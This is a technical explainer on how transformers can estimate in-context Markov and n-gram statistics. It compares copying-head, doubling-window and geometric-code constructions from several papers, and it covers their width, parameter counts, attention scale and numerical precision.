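For the prompt A B C B A A B with k = 2, the context is the final "A B". That pair occurred once before, at the start, where C followed it. The order-2 count estimator therefore gives C a probability of 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | A | B | C | B | A | A | B |
| One place back | – | A | B | C | B | A | A |
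| Two places back | – | – | A | B | C | B | A |
| One back equals B | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Two back equals A | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Score from position 7 | – | – | 2β | 0 | β | 0 | β |

Position 3 matches both tokens, position 5 matches only the more recent one, and position 7 matches only the older one. With β = 5, position 3 receives 98.7 percent of the attention weight, and in the limit of hard attention it receives all the weight. At lower β, the partial matches keep a noticeable share, which smooths the estimate.

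Without the shift in M, the head would compare the two tokens before position 7, A and A, with the two tokens before each position, including position 7 itself. Position 7 would match perfectly, so the head would return B, the token already at position 7.

Setting $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ to zero gives a simpler estimator. With $\beta_2 = 0$, the order-1 rule remains, which averages positions 3 and 5 and splits its prediction between C and A. With $\beta_1 = 0$, the estimator conditions only on the token two places before the prediction, so it matches positions 3 and 7 and splits its prediction between C and B. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, study a network of the same design and count both kinds of reduced estimator as "sub-n-grams".

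The first k positions need separate treatment because they have fewer than k predecessors. If there is no token ℓ places back, head ℓ's scores are all zero, so it stores the average of the tokens so far. D'Angelo and colleagues exclude these positions with a large negative positional score in the second layer. This penalty depends on the distance from the end of the prompt, so it suits a network that predicts only the token after a prompt of known length. Without the penalty, an early position can be mistaken for a full match only if the last k tokens all equal the prompt's first token, which becomes rarer as k grows.

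A longer context is also less likely to have appeared earlier in the sequence. If it hasn't, no position reaches the full-match score of kβ. A sharp matching head then averages over the best partial matches, whereas the count estimator is undefined.

### The width of the construction

Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same result for an ordinary residual stream in their Theorem 4.4, with k heads in the first layer and a width of

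$$(k+2)S + k + 1$$

The k + 2 blocks of S coordinates hold the current token, its k predecessors and the output. The remaining k + 1 coordinates handle position. One holds a constant that the first-layer queries read, and the other k encode distance. The positional vector for a source ℓ places back has a 1 in coordinate ℓ, and head ℓ's key matrix reads only that coordinate. The formula gives 3S + 2 coordinates for k = 1, matching their first-order proof, and 54 for S = 10 and k = 3.

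D'Angelo and colleagues add positional numbers directly to the attention scores, so they need no coordinates for position. Their network is still wider, with 2(k + 1)S coordinates, or 80 in this example, because the disentangled transformer appends everything the matching head averages, including the stored predecessors. The readout uses only one block.

The second-layer matrices in the proof of Theorem 4.4 need a correction before they are implemented, because their identity blocks have size kS + 1 instead of kS. The extra row multiplies the query's constant by the last coordinate of the candidate's own token. Every position that holds the last token in the vocabulary then scores one unit too much, so it can tie with a full match when it agrees on only k − 1 tokens. The correct blocks start at the current token in the query and one block later in the key. Rajaraman and colleagues use the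 correct size in their proof for deeper networks, and the error doesn't affect the stated width.

Copying heads can also work in series. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examined a trained eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, prompted with strings from randomly generated formal languages. The attention maps showed previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3. The layer-3 head copies the previous position's vector, which already includes information about the token before it, so each position receives the identities of the two preceding tokens. A head in layer 5 then appeared to attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. This arrangement needs fewer heads per layer but more layers. The construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* avoids the extra layers.

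### From recent tokens to a fixed graph

Copying heads attend by position alone, so they can look back a different distance from each position. Nichani and colleagues use this freedom to generalize the Markov chain. In their task, a directed graph assigns each position i a set of earlier positions p(i), called its parents, and the token at i depends only on the tokens at its parents. The graph is the same for every prompt, so the network can store it in its weights, but it has to estimate the transition probabilities from each prompt because they change.

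In the basic version, each position has at most one parent. The last token has none. It is a uniformly random query, and the target is drawn from that token's transition probabilities.

Each position starts with a one-hot code for its token and another for its location, which takes S + T coordinates. The first-layer score matrix uses only the location codes, and its nonzero block is the graph's adjacency matrix multiplied by a large constant:

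$$A^{(1)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } j = p(i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each position with a parent attends to that parent and stores its token. The second layer is the same as in the first-order construction, with one block βI that compares the current token with the stored ones. Its output approaches the count estimator taken over the edges of the graph:

$$\hat\pi(s \mid x_T) = \frac{\#\{\,i : x_{p(i)} = x_T \text{ and } x_i = s\,\}}{\#\{\,i : x_{p(i)} = x_T\,\}}$$

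The Markov chain is the case p(i) = i − 1. The adjacency matrix then has ones just below the diagonal, which makes the first layer a previous-token head.

The item-label task is another case. Items and labels alternate in the prompt, which ends with an item whose label the network must predict. Each label's parent is the item just before it, and items have no parents. In the example used by Nichani and colleagues, each label is a function of its item, and the function changes with every prompt.

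The two graphs can give different answers for the same prompt. In B A A C B A A, read as item-label pairs, B has the label A, A has the label C, and the final A is the query.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | A | C | B | A | A |
| Parent's token in the chain | – | B | A | A | C | B | – |
| Parent's token in the item-label graph | – | B | – | A | – | B | – |

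In the chain, the parents of positions 3 and 4 both hold the token A, so A and C each get probability 1/2. In the item-label graph, only position 4 has a parent holding A, so C gets probability 1. The second-layer weights are the same in both cases. A relative encoding could not produce the item-label graph, because it would make every position, including the items, attend one place back.

Positions without parents cause some interference. All their first-layer scores are zero, so they attend equally to themselves and everything before them and store an average. Their second-layer score is β times the share of tokens up to and including that position that equal the query. In the item-label example, position 3 scores 2β/3, since two of the first three tokens are A. Hard attention still selects position 4, but its score is only β/3 higher. The interference weakens in longer prompts with many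 equally common tokens, where these shares are close to 1/S.

For k parents per position, Nichani and colleagues use k first-layer heads, with head ℓ attending to the ℓ-th parent. The parents need not be at constant distances. In one example, position i depends on position i − 1 and on a position about halfway back to the start. The matching head must compare the parents of each earlier position with the parents of position T + 1, the one to predict. At the last position, T, head ℓ therefore copies the ℓ-th parent of T + 1 instead of the ℓ-th parent of T. The two sets of tokens then occupy the same blocks, so the second-layer matrix needs no shift. Its diagonal blocks are identity matrices, except for block 0, which is zero.

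This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, position T always matches itself, which adds one false count for the last token. For the prompt A B C B A A B and k = 2, hard attention gives C and B probability 1/2 each, whereas the count estimator gives C probability 1. Like the false match at position 1 in the first-order construction, this one matters less as genuine matches accumulate. Second, the network can predict only at the last position, because a position must store the next position's parents to make a prediction but its own parents to serve as a key.

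For a Markov chain, the shifted matrix avoids both problems. Most of the tokens in the context for position T + 1 are also predecessors of position T, so queries and keys can use the same copies. Gaps in the context prevent this sharing. Varre and colleagues note that the counting approach extends to tokens that depend, for example, on those two and four places back. In that case, the shifted design needs copies from two and four places back for the keys and from one and three places back for the queries, so it uses four copying heads for two parents. Nichani and colleagues' arrangement needs two, but again works only for predictions at the end of the prompt. They also prove that gradient descent can find the graph, though only for a simplified network and one parent per position.

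### Order-k matching is not k-hop induction

A similar name refers to a different task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define k-hop induction as a chain of k look-ups, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Since k already stands for the context length, write q for the number of hops. One hop from position i leads to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of its token:

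$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^q(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{q-1}(i)\big)$$

The answer is the token at $\mathrm{find}^q(T)$. If a look-up finds no earlier occurrence, the task has a special "undefined" output.

In the prompt A B C B A A B, the last token is B. The previous B is at position 4, so the first hop leads to position 5, which holds A. The most recent A before that is at position 1, so the second hop leads to position 2, which holds B. Two-hop induction therefore predicts B, whereas order-2 matching predicts C because it matches the pair "A B" in a single step. A third hop is undefined, since no B comes before position 2.

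For q = 1 and k = 1, the two tasks differ only in how they treat repeated matches: a hop follows the most recent match, while the count estimator averages over all of them. For larger values, order-k matching compares k tokens at distances that are the same for every prompt, so copying heads can gather them whatever the tokens are. In a chain of hops, however, the tokens found along the way determine where to look next, so no fixed attention pattern can follow the chain.

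Hopping therefore requires more layers, whereas the k-head construction has two layers regardless of k. Sanford and colleagues solve the q-hop task with $\lfloor \log_2 q \rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and constant width, in a model that allows any computation within a single position. The first two layers form an induction head that returns the position of the match as well as its token, so every position then holds a pointer to the end of its first hop. In the third layer, each position looks up the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which gives the second hop. In the example, position 7 points to position 5, which points to position 2, so position 7 copies the pointer to position 2. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, and the construction combines powers of two to reach other values of q.

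Their trained models followed the same pattern. On sequences of 100 tokens from a four-token alphabet, four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. Sanford and colleagues also prove, under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, that the depth must grow in proportion to log q unless the width times the number of heads grows almost as fast as q. This result applies when q grows as a power of the sequence length, up to its square root.

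*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention-only layer with q heads cannot solve the (q + 1)-hop task. The proof encodes q + 1 bits as a hop problem whose answer reveals whether the number of ones is odd or even, which such a layer cannot compute.

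## Longer contexts with one or two heads in the first layer

The construction with one copying head per lag needs eight heads for a context of eight tokens. A deeper network can use only one head per layer by gathering the tokens in several rounds. A network of fixed depth can use only one or two heads if it packs all k tokens into a single vector of length S that preserves their order.

### Doubling the window with each layer

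Rajaraman and colleagues prove the deeper version in Theorem 4.5, using only attention. In the first layer, each position collects the token one place back, so it holds two tokens. In the second layer, it collects what the position two places back holds, which brings the total to four. The heads in the third and fourth layers attend four and eight places back. After $m$ layers, every position holds the last $2^m$ tokens, each recoverable from its own block. A final matching head then compares contexts, using the same shifted identity blocks as the k-head construction.

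In the printed weights, each copying head splits its attention equally between its own position and the earlier one, so it writes the sum of their vectors. The last layer then needs a linear map to subtract the vector from the head's own position. This subtraction would be unnecessary if the head attended only to the earlier position, because it would then store the copy directly.

A candidate position must hold its own token and its k predecessors, so the window must cover k + 1 tokens. That takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ copying layers. Theorem 4.5 gives this number as the total, which leaves out the matching layer. For k = 1 it would mean that one layer is enough. It also conflicts with Theorem 6.3 in the same paper, which rules out three layers for k ≥ 6 if the earlier layers attend by position alone. The formula in Theorem 4.5 would allow three layers for k = 6 and k = 7. Counting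 the matching layer gives

$$L = \lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$$

which is 2 for k = 1, 4 for k = 7 and 11 for k = 1,000. The saving is in heads only. Each stored token still has its own block, so the width grows in proportion to k. With S = 10 and k = 3, the printed design has 53 coordinates, against 54 for the k-head version.

Heads and layers can also replace each other in a simpler task, where the n-gram probabilities are fixed in the weights rather than estimated from the prompt. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) represent any such n-gram model with either k heads or k layers (n − 1 in their notation), using hard attention or a sparse variant that can give positions exactly zero weight.

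### Packing k tokens into one vector

A head that attends equally to the last k positions returns the average of their tokens. The average shows which tokens occurred but not where, so "A B" and "B A" give the same average. Giving each token three times the weight of the token after it makes every possible context produce a different vector.

Softmax produces such weights easily, because it turns sums into products. Let the head's positional numbers be

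$$r_\ell = \begin{cases} \delta + \ell \ln 3 & \text{if } 1 \le \ell \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with zero query and key matrices. Exponentiating gives $e^{\delta}\,3^\ell$ inside the window and 1 outside it. As δ grows, the positions outside lose their share, while the ratios inside stay at exactly 3. The constant has to be added. The proof by Rajaraman and colleagues multiplies the scores by it instead, and in the limit this would send all the attention to the oldest token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* has the additive form.

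For k = 3, the weights on the tokens one, two and three places back are 3/39, 9/39 and 27/39, or 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Suppose the three tokens before a position are B A A, oldest first. The coordinate for A is 4/13 and the one for B is 9/13. In base 3 the numerators are 011 and 100. Each 1 marks a place where the token occurred, so A is in the two newer places and B is in the oldest.

This method distinguishes any two different contexts. The oldest position where they differ has some weight $3^m$ before division by the total. All the newer positions together have weight $1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{m-1} = (3^m - 1)/2$, less than half as much, so they cannot cancel the difference, and the codes must differ in at least two coordinates.

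### One code for the query and one for the key

As in the k-head construction, the context at position T includes the current token, while the context at a candidate position j leaves it out. Each position therefore needs two codes:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{\ell=0}^{k-1} 3^{\ell}\, e_{x_{i-\ell}}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} 3^{\ell-1}\, e_{x_{i-\ell}}, \qquad C = \frac{3^k-1}{2}$$

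The query code $u_i$ describes the context ending at $i$, and the key code $v_i = u_{i-1}$ describes the context ending at $i-1$. A candidate position $j$ matches when $v_j = u_T$.

With k copying heads, a single stack of tokens could serve both purposes, because the score matrix could pair each block with the next one. A code instead adds the tokens together, and no linear map can separate them for k ≥ 2. Suppose k = 2 and a linear map returns the oldest token. The codes of "A A" and "B B" are A and B, so the map must send A to A and B to B, which makes it the identity on both coordinates. But the code of "A B" is 3/4 A plus 1/4 B, which the identity leaves unchanged instead of returning A.

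### Turning a dot product into an equality test

Comparing the two codes by a plain dot product gives wrong answers. In the earlier prompt A B C B A A B with k = 2, the only true match is position 3, which holds C. The query code is $u_7 = \tfrac34 e_A + \tfrac14 e_B$.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | B | A | A | B |
| Two tokens before it | A B | B C | C B | B A | A A |
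| Dot product of the codes | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| After scaling both to length one | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The plain dot product is highest at position 7, a false match, so a sharp matching head would predict B. The score is inflated because the context there repeats a token, which puts all the weight on one coordinate and makes the vector longer, and a dot product grows with vector length.

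Dividing each code by its length removes the advantage. For vectors of length one, written with hats,

$$\hat u_T^\top \hat v_j = 1 - \tfrac12 \lVert \hat u_T - \hat v_j \rVert^2$$

so the score is highest when the two vectors are identical. Normalisation does not make different contexts look the same, because the coordinates of every code add up to one. Two codes that point in the same direction must therefore be equal.

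Different contexts can have nearly equal codes. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the normalised codes of different contexts are at least $3^{-k}$ apart. For k = 3, the normalised codes of "A A A" and "A A B" have a dot product of 0.9965, compared with 1 for equal codes, so the head needs a large attention scale to separate them.

Layer normalisation does the division, but it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, not by the vector's length. Rajaraman and colleagues remove this difference by storing every vector x together with −x. The combined vector has mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt d$, where d is the number of coordinates in x. The output is then $\hat x$ times a known constant. Storing both vectors doubles the width of the network.

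A code's entries are never negative, so ReLU sets its negative copy to zero. The block-diagonal feedforward matrices in the proof by Rajaraman and colleagues have this problem. A linear map between the ReLU and the normalisation has to produce the negative copy.

For long contexts, a different score matrix could not have replaced the normalisation. Rajaraman and colleagues consider two-layer networks without feedforward layers or layer normalisation, whose first-layer heads attend by position alone. They prove that with k − 3 or fewer such heads, the second layer cannot always attend most to the exact matches, so one head is not enough when k is 4 or more. With few heads, the first layer passes on only a few weighted sums of the context, and the second layer computes its score from products of those sums. This score has too low a rank to be highest at an exact match for every context. The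 theorem doesn't cover first-layer heads that respond to content, which might work differently.

The equality test also ranks partial matches differently from the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, in which each context token that matches the query's in the same place can add the same amount to the score. In the table, position 5 shares the newer context token with the query and scores 0.10, while position 7 shares the older one and scores 0.95. Position 6 matches in neither place but scores 0.60 because it has the same two tokens in the opposite order. The two designs have the same hard-attention limit when the context has occurred before, but at a lower attention scale they weight partial matches differently.

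### From three layers to two

In Theorem 5.1 by Rajaraman and colleagues, three layers with one head each are enough for any k. The head in layer 1 attends to distances 0 to k − 1 and writes the query code. The head in layer 2 attends to distances 1 to k and writes the key code. After each of these heads, a feedforward network selects the new code and layer normalisation scales it to length one. The head in layer 3 compares the normalised codes and copies the tokens at the best matches.

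The two codes do not depend on each other, so they can be computed in parallel. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Theorem 2) puts both heads in the first layer, so the construction has two attention layers, with two heads in the first and one in the second. The two first-layer heads share one set of position vectors, whose three coordinates mark distance 0, distances 1 to k − 1, and distance k. The head for the query code uses the first two coordinates, and the head for the key code uses the last two.

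The residual stream consists of these three coordinates and six blocks, for a total width of 6S + 3. The blocks hold the current token, the query code, the normalised query code, the key code, the normalised key code, and the output. For S = 10, the width is 63 regardless of context length, or 126 once every vector has a negative copy. As printed, the value matrices for the two heads both write into the key-code block, so an implementation must redirect the output of the query-code head.

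The paper gives two versions of the two-head network. One has two feedforward stages that normalise the codes. The other has no feedforward stages and applies layer normalisation directly to the queries and keys of the matching head, so its only nonlinear operations are softmax and the normalisation.

### The construction with one head in each layer

Theorem 3 of *What One Cannot, Two Can* removes the remaining extra head. The first layer computes only the key code, and the feedforward layers derive the query code from it. This is possible because the two windows overlap in all but two tokens. Moving from the context ending at i − 1 to the one ending at i adds the current token, which is still in the residual stream, and drops the token k places back. The other k − 1 tokens each move one place further into the past, so their weights triple:

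$$u_i = 3v_i + \frac{e_{x_i} - 3^k e_{x_{i-k}}}{1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}}$$

In this identity, tripling $v_i$ gives the tokens at distances 1 to k the weights $3^1/C, \dots, 3^k/C$. Adding $e_{x_i}/C$ supplies the weight at distance 0, and the last term removes the weight at distance k. This leaves $u_i$, by definition.

The only unknown on the right-hand side is $x_{i-k}$, the oldest token in the key code. Its weight makes it easy to find. For k = 3, the coordinate of the oldest token is at least 27/39, while any other token can reach at most 3/39 + 9/39 = 12/39, even if it fills both newer places. The network subtracts 12/39 from every coordinate and applies ReLU. Only the oldest token's coordinate stays positive. For general k, the amount subtracted is

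$$\frac{3^{k-1}-1}{2C}$$

The surviving coordinate ranges from 5/13, if the oldest token occurs only once in the window, to 9/13, if it fills the whole window. Layer normalisation sets it to 1 in every case, which produces the one-hot vector $e_{x_{i-k}}$ that the formula requires.

Suppose k = 3 and a position holds C and follows B A A. The query code at that position should describe "A A C".

| Step | A | B | C |
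|---|---|---|---|
| Key code from the attention head | 4/13 | 9/13 | 0 |
| Subtract 4/13 and apply ReLU | 0 | 5/13 | 0 |
| Normalise to get the oldest token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Triple the key code | 12/13 | 27/13 | 0 |
| Add 1/13 of the current token | 12/13 | 27/13 | 1/13 |
| Subtract 27/13 of the oldest token | 12/13 | 0 | 1/13 |

The last row is the code of "A A C": the two A's have weights 9/13 and 3/13, and C has 1/13.

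The coefficient of $v_i$ should be 3, not 3/C as printed in the paper, because the softmax has already divided the key code by C. The two coefficients agree only for k = 1. In the example, the printed coefficient would give A and C nearly equal weights after the ReLU (12/169 and 13/169) instead of a ratio of 12 to 1.

The paper's main version has three feedforward stages between the attention layers. One isolates the oldest token, one computes and normalises the query code, and one normalises the key code. Each stage has its own ReLU, layer normalisation and skip connection. A standard transformer has only one feedforward network after each attention layer, so "two layers" here refers to the attention layers. A second version uses two stages and normalises the queries and keys inside the matching head instead.

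The main version also handles the start of the prompt, where a position has fewer than k predecessors. The first head adds the number $3^\ell$ to the value it reads from distance ℓ and stores the weighted average in a spare coordinate. For k = 3, this average is 21 at every position with at least three predecessors, 7.5 at the position with two, and 3 at the position with one. The paper gives the average for positions with at least k predecessors as $3^{k+1}/5$, but the sum comes to $3(3^k+1)/4$. This error is harmless because the order of the values is the same. The matching head multiplies the numbers stored at the two positions and adds the product to the score, which gives every early position a much lower score than the others. This prevents the false match at position 1 without needing a BOS token.

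The version with normalised queries and keys omits this marker, so an early position can still tie with the true matches, as in the first-order construction.

### Why the weights grow by a factor of three

Powers of two would also give every context its own code, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them in their proof sketch but use powers of three in the full proof. Either base works in the three-layer and two-head constructions, because no step has to extract a token from a code. The base matters in the one-head construction because it has to extract the oldest token.

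With base b, the oldest token has weight $b^{k-1}$, and all the newer ones together have $(b^{k-1}-1)/(b-1)$. Relative to the total weight, the gap between them is

$$\frac{(b-2)\,b^{k-1}+1}{b^k-1}$$

For b = 2, the first term in the numerator is zero, so the gap is $1/(2^k-1)$, which shrinks exponentially as the context gets longer. For b = 3, the gap is always above 1/3.

| Base | Oldest token at least, k = 10 | Any other token at most, k = 10 | Gap, k = 3 | Gap, k = 10 |
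|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.385 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.524 | 0.500 |

In exact arithmetic, base 2 would still work for any fixed k, but an error of 0.1% in the attention weights could put the wrong token above the threshold when k = 10. Base 3 tolerates much larger errors, especially if the threshold is 1/2, which is halfway between the two limits for every k. The printed threshold is at the lower limit, so a small error can put a second token above it, although normalisation keeps that token's share small.

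A larger base makes mismatches harder to detect in the matching step. The newest token's share of the total weight is $(b-1)/(b^k-1)$, and a mismatch in that token alone must still be detectable. For k = 10, the share is 1/1,023 in base 2, 1/29,524 in base 3 and 1/349,525 in base 4. Three is the smallest whole-number base that keeps the threshold gap from closing.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) states the general obstacle as a "digit-gap principle". A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. It can extract the leading digit of a number only if values with different leading digits are separated by a gap, within which the function can go from 0 to 1. The base-2 code has such a gap for every finite k, but the gap shrinks to zero as the context length goes to infinity.

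With base 3, the rise can be the same for all k. The coordinate of the oldest token is always above 2/3, and every other coordinate is below 1/3. Two ReLU units per token therefore recover the oldest token exactly:

$$e_{x_{i-k}} = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(v_i - \tfrac13\right) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(v_i - \tfrac23\right)$$

Here the subtraction applies to every coordinate. A coordinate below 1/3 gives 0, and one above 2/3 gives 3 × 1/3 = 1. The formula therefore isolates the token without layer normalisation. A single ordinary feedforward network with 4S hidden units can then compute the query code, using 2S units for the formula and 2S to pass on the key code and the current token. The one-head design needs this network to replace the missing head, and it needs normalised queries and keys in the matching head to test for equality.

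The oldest token has the largest weight, so it is the leading digit and the network can find it with a single threshold. If the newest token had the largest weight, the oldest would be the last digit, and the network would first have to remove the k − 1 digits above it. The first-layer weights of a trained one-head model for k = 3 also increase with distance.

Codes of this kind are much older than transformers. Siegelmann and Sontag used one in the early 1990s to let a recurrent network store a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) sets out their version, which writes a stack of zeros and ones as a base-4 fraction v, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. A threshold applied to 4v − 2 reads the top item I, and removing it is the map

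$$v \mapsto 4v - 2I - 1$$

This multiplies by the base and subtracts the leading digit, as the one-head transformer triples the key code and subtracts the oldest token. The transformer also adds the current token as a new last digit, so its code works as a queue, where items enter at one end and leave at the other. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the same base-4 digits to store the tape of a Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer, in a ReLU network.

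## Width, heads, depth and numerical precision

Geometric codes let a network of fixed size match contexts of any length, but only in exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, a longer context needs more bits and a larger attention scale. The table compares the constructions. d is the width of the residual stream, L is the number of attention layers, and the last column leaves out softmax and the final readout.

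| Construction | Order | Layers | Heads per layer | Width d | Parameters | Bits per number | Other non-linear operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3S | 21S² + 3TS | – | none |
| *Birth of a Transformer* | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | not fixed | 9d² + (S+T)d | – | none |
| Nichani and colleagues | k | 2 | k, 1 | S + T at the start | (k + (k+1)²)(S+T)² + T(S+T) | – | none |
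| Rajaraman and colleagues, copying heads | k | 2 | k, 1 | (k+2)S + k + 1 | 3(k+1)d² + (S+T)d | order log T | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, doubling window | k | L = ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ + 1 | 1 in each | at most 2k(S+1) + S | 3Ld² + (S+T)d | order log T | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, geometric codes | k | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 6S + 3 | 15d² + (S+T)d | order log T + k | ReLU, layer normalisation |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, two heads | k | 2 | 2, 1 | 6S + 3 | 11d² + (S+T)d | order log T + k | ReLU, layer normalisation |
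| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, one head | k | 2 | 1, 1 | 6S + 3 | 9d² + (S+T)d | order log T + k | ReLU, layer normalisation |

A dash means that neither of the two papers that give bit counts covers that construction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives the parameter formulas for five of the rows. The formulas for the copying heads, the doubling window and the two-head network count parameters the same way, with three d × d matrices per attention head, one per feedforward stage, and d numbers for each token and each distance.

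### What the parameter counts measure

For S = 10 and T = 1,000, the formulas give these totals:

| Construction | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues (order 1 only) | 32,100 | 32,100 |
| Nichani and colleagues | 20,391,900 | 91,798,900 |
| Copying heads | 89,532 | 430,877 |
| Doubling window | 78,811 | 636,125 |
| Geometric codes, three layers | 123,165 | 123,165 |
| Geometric codes, two layers, two heads | 107,289 | 107,289 |
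| Geometric codes, two layers, one head | 99,351 | 99,351 |

The value of the formula for *Birth of a Transformer* depends on the choice of d. At d = 63 it is 99,351, the same as for the one-head network, because the two formulas are identical.

Nichani and colleagues' network has 20 million parameters because its one-hot position codes give every attention matrix about a million entries. Rajaraman and colleagues' copying-head design also uses k heads, but it encodes only distances and needs less than half a percent as many parameters.

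With three tokens of context, copying heads need fewer parameters than the one-head network. The one-head network becomes the smaller of the two at k = 4, where copying heads need 129,025 parameters. Including the negative copies for layer normalisation raises the one-head total to 270,144, so the one-head network is then smaller only from k = 7. Root-mean-square normalisation, which does not subtract the mean, would make the negative copies unnecessary.

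Removing the third layer saves fewer parameters than the published formulas suggest. The three-layer network's coefficient of 15 includes two feedforward matrices per layer. But in the proof, the first of these matrices is the identity in layers 1 and 2, and the feedforward network in layer 3 outputs zero. Without these four matrices, the count is 11d², as in the two-head network, and the difference from the one-head network falls from 23,814 parameters to 7,938.

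Most of these parameters are also zero. In the one-head network, 63,000 of the 99,351 parameters are in position vectors for a thousand distances, and only the vectors for distances 0 to k have non-zero entries.

### What the bit counts mean

Rajaraman and colleagues remark that their attention-only constructions need O(log T) bits per number to match the count estimator, a fraction whose denominator is at most T, up to an error of O(1/T). Rounding a number to b binary places changes it by less than $2^{-b}$, so $\log_2 T$ places, or 10 for T = 1,000, keep the error of one number below 1/T. If the network rounds all T attention weights separately, the errors can add up, and the same guarantee requires $2\log_2 T$ places, or 20, which is still O(log T).

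For the geometric codes, they write that Ω(log T + k) bits should suffice, again with an error of O(1/T). Here Ω means that some constant multiple of log T + k is enough, although the symbol usually marks a lower bound. They reason that no weight exceeds exp(k), so k further bits can hold the larger numbers. They present this as a remark, and their proof does not bound the rounding error. *What One Cannot, Two Can* adopts the same figure for its two-layer networks.

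### How large the attention scale must be

Both papers let the attention scale go to infinity, so neither gives a finite value that suffices. The estimate below follows from their score formulas but appears in neither paper.

Suppose that before scaling, an exact match scores at least Δ more than any other position. After scaling by β, every other position has at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ times the weight of a match. If the prompt contains only one match, the other positions together receive at most $T e^{-\beta\Delta}$ of the attention. This is at most 1/T when

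$$\beta \ge \frac{2\ln T}{\Delta}$$

With k copying heads, the score is the number of agreeing tokens, so Δ = 1 for every k. The required scale is 2 ln T, or about 13.8 for T = 1,000.

With geometric codes, Δ is the difference between 1 and the cosine of two nearly equal codes. Take a context of k distinct tokens and replace the newest with another token that the context does not contain. Before division by their length, the two codes share the weights 3, 9, …, $3^{k-1}$ and differ only in where they place the weight 1. Their cosine is therefore

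$$\frac{9 + 9^2 + \dots + 9^{k-1}}{1 + 9 + \dots + 9^{k-1}} = 1 - \frac{8}{9^k-1}$$

For k = 3, the lead is 8/728 = 1/91. Repeated tokens make it smaller. The codes of "A A A" and "A A B" have a lead of only 0.0035, and the lead approaches $2/9^k$ for longer contexts of this kind.

Lemma C.1 of Rajaraman and colleagues shows that normalised codes are at least $3^{-k}$ apart. The cosine falls short of 1 by half the squared distance, so Δ is at least $9^{-k}/2$. Both leads are consistent with this bound, at about 16 times the minimum for distinct tokens and four to five times the minimum for repeated tokens.

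| Case, T = 1,000 | Δ, k = 3 | Scale, k = 3 | Δ, k = 8 | Scale, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads, one token differs | 1 | 13.8 | 1 | 13.8 |
| Code of distinct tokens, newest differs | 0.011 | 1,257 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁷ |
| Code of equal tokens, newest differs | 0.0035 | 4,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| Minimum from Lemma C.1 | 0.00069 | 20,100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |

The scale for geometric codes therefore grows like $9^k \ln T$ in the worst case. The factor of 2 in front of $\ln T$ covers prompts with one exact match and a number of near matches proportional to $T$. When exact matches are about as common as near matches, half the scale gives a similar error.

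The construction splits the scale equally between the query and key matrices, so the entries of each are about 8,600 for k = 8 with distinct tokens. These entries are larger than exp(8) ≈ 2,981, but their size still grows exponentially in k, so the number of bits grows linearly in k, as the remark by Rajaraman and colleagues requires.

The first layer does not need such a steep scale. The constant δ that separates the window from older positions can stay at 2 ln T, because even the newest token in the window then has about $3T^2$ times the weight of any single position outside it. All the outside positions together have less than 1/(3T) of the newest token's weight.

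Ordinary number formats limit k to small values. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With distinct tokens, the cosine of a true match exceeds that of a near match by three times this spacing for k = 8, but by less than half of it for k = 9. At k = 9, the cosine of a near match therefore rounds to exactly 1, and no attention scale can separate it from a true match.

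The main version of the one-head network loses precision sooner. To exclude the first k positions, it adds the product of two stored markers to the cosine. For k = 8 each marker is 4,921.5, so the product is about 24 million. Single-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart, so rounding removes the cosine from the sum entirely. In exact arithmetic the product is harmless because it is the same for every later position. A marker of 0 or 1 with a moderate penalty would also exclude the first k positions, without the large numbers.

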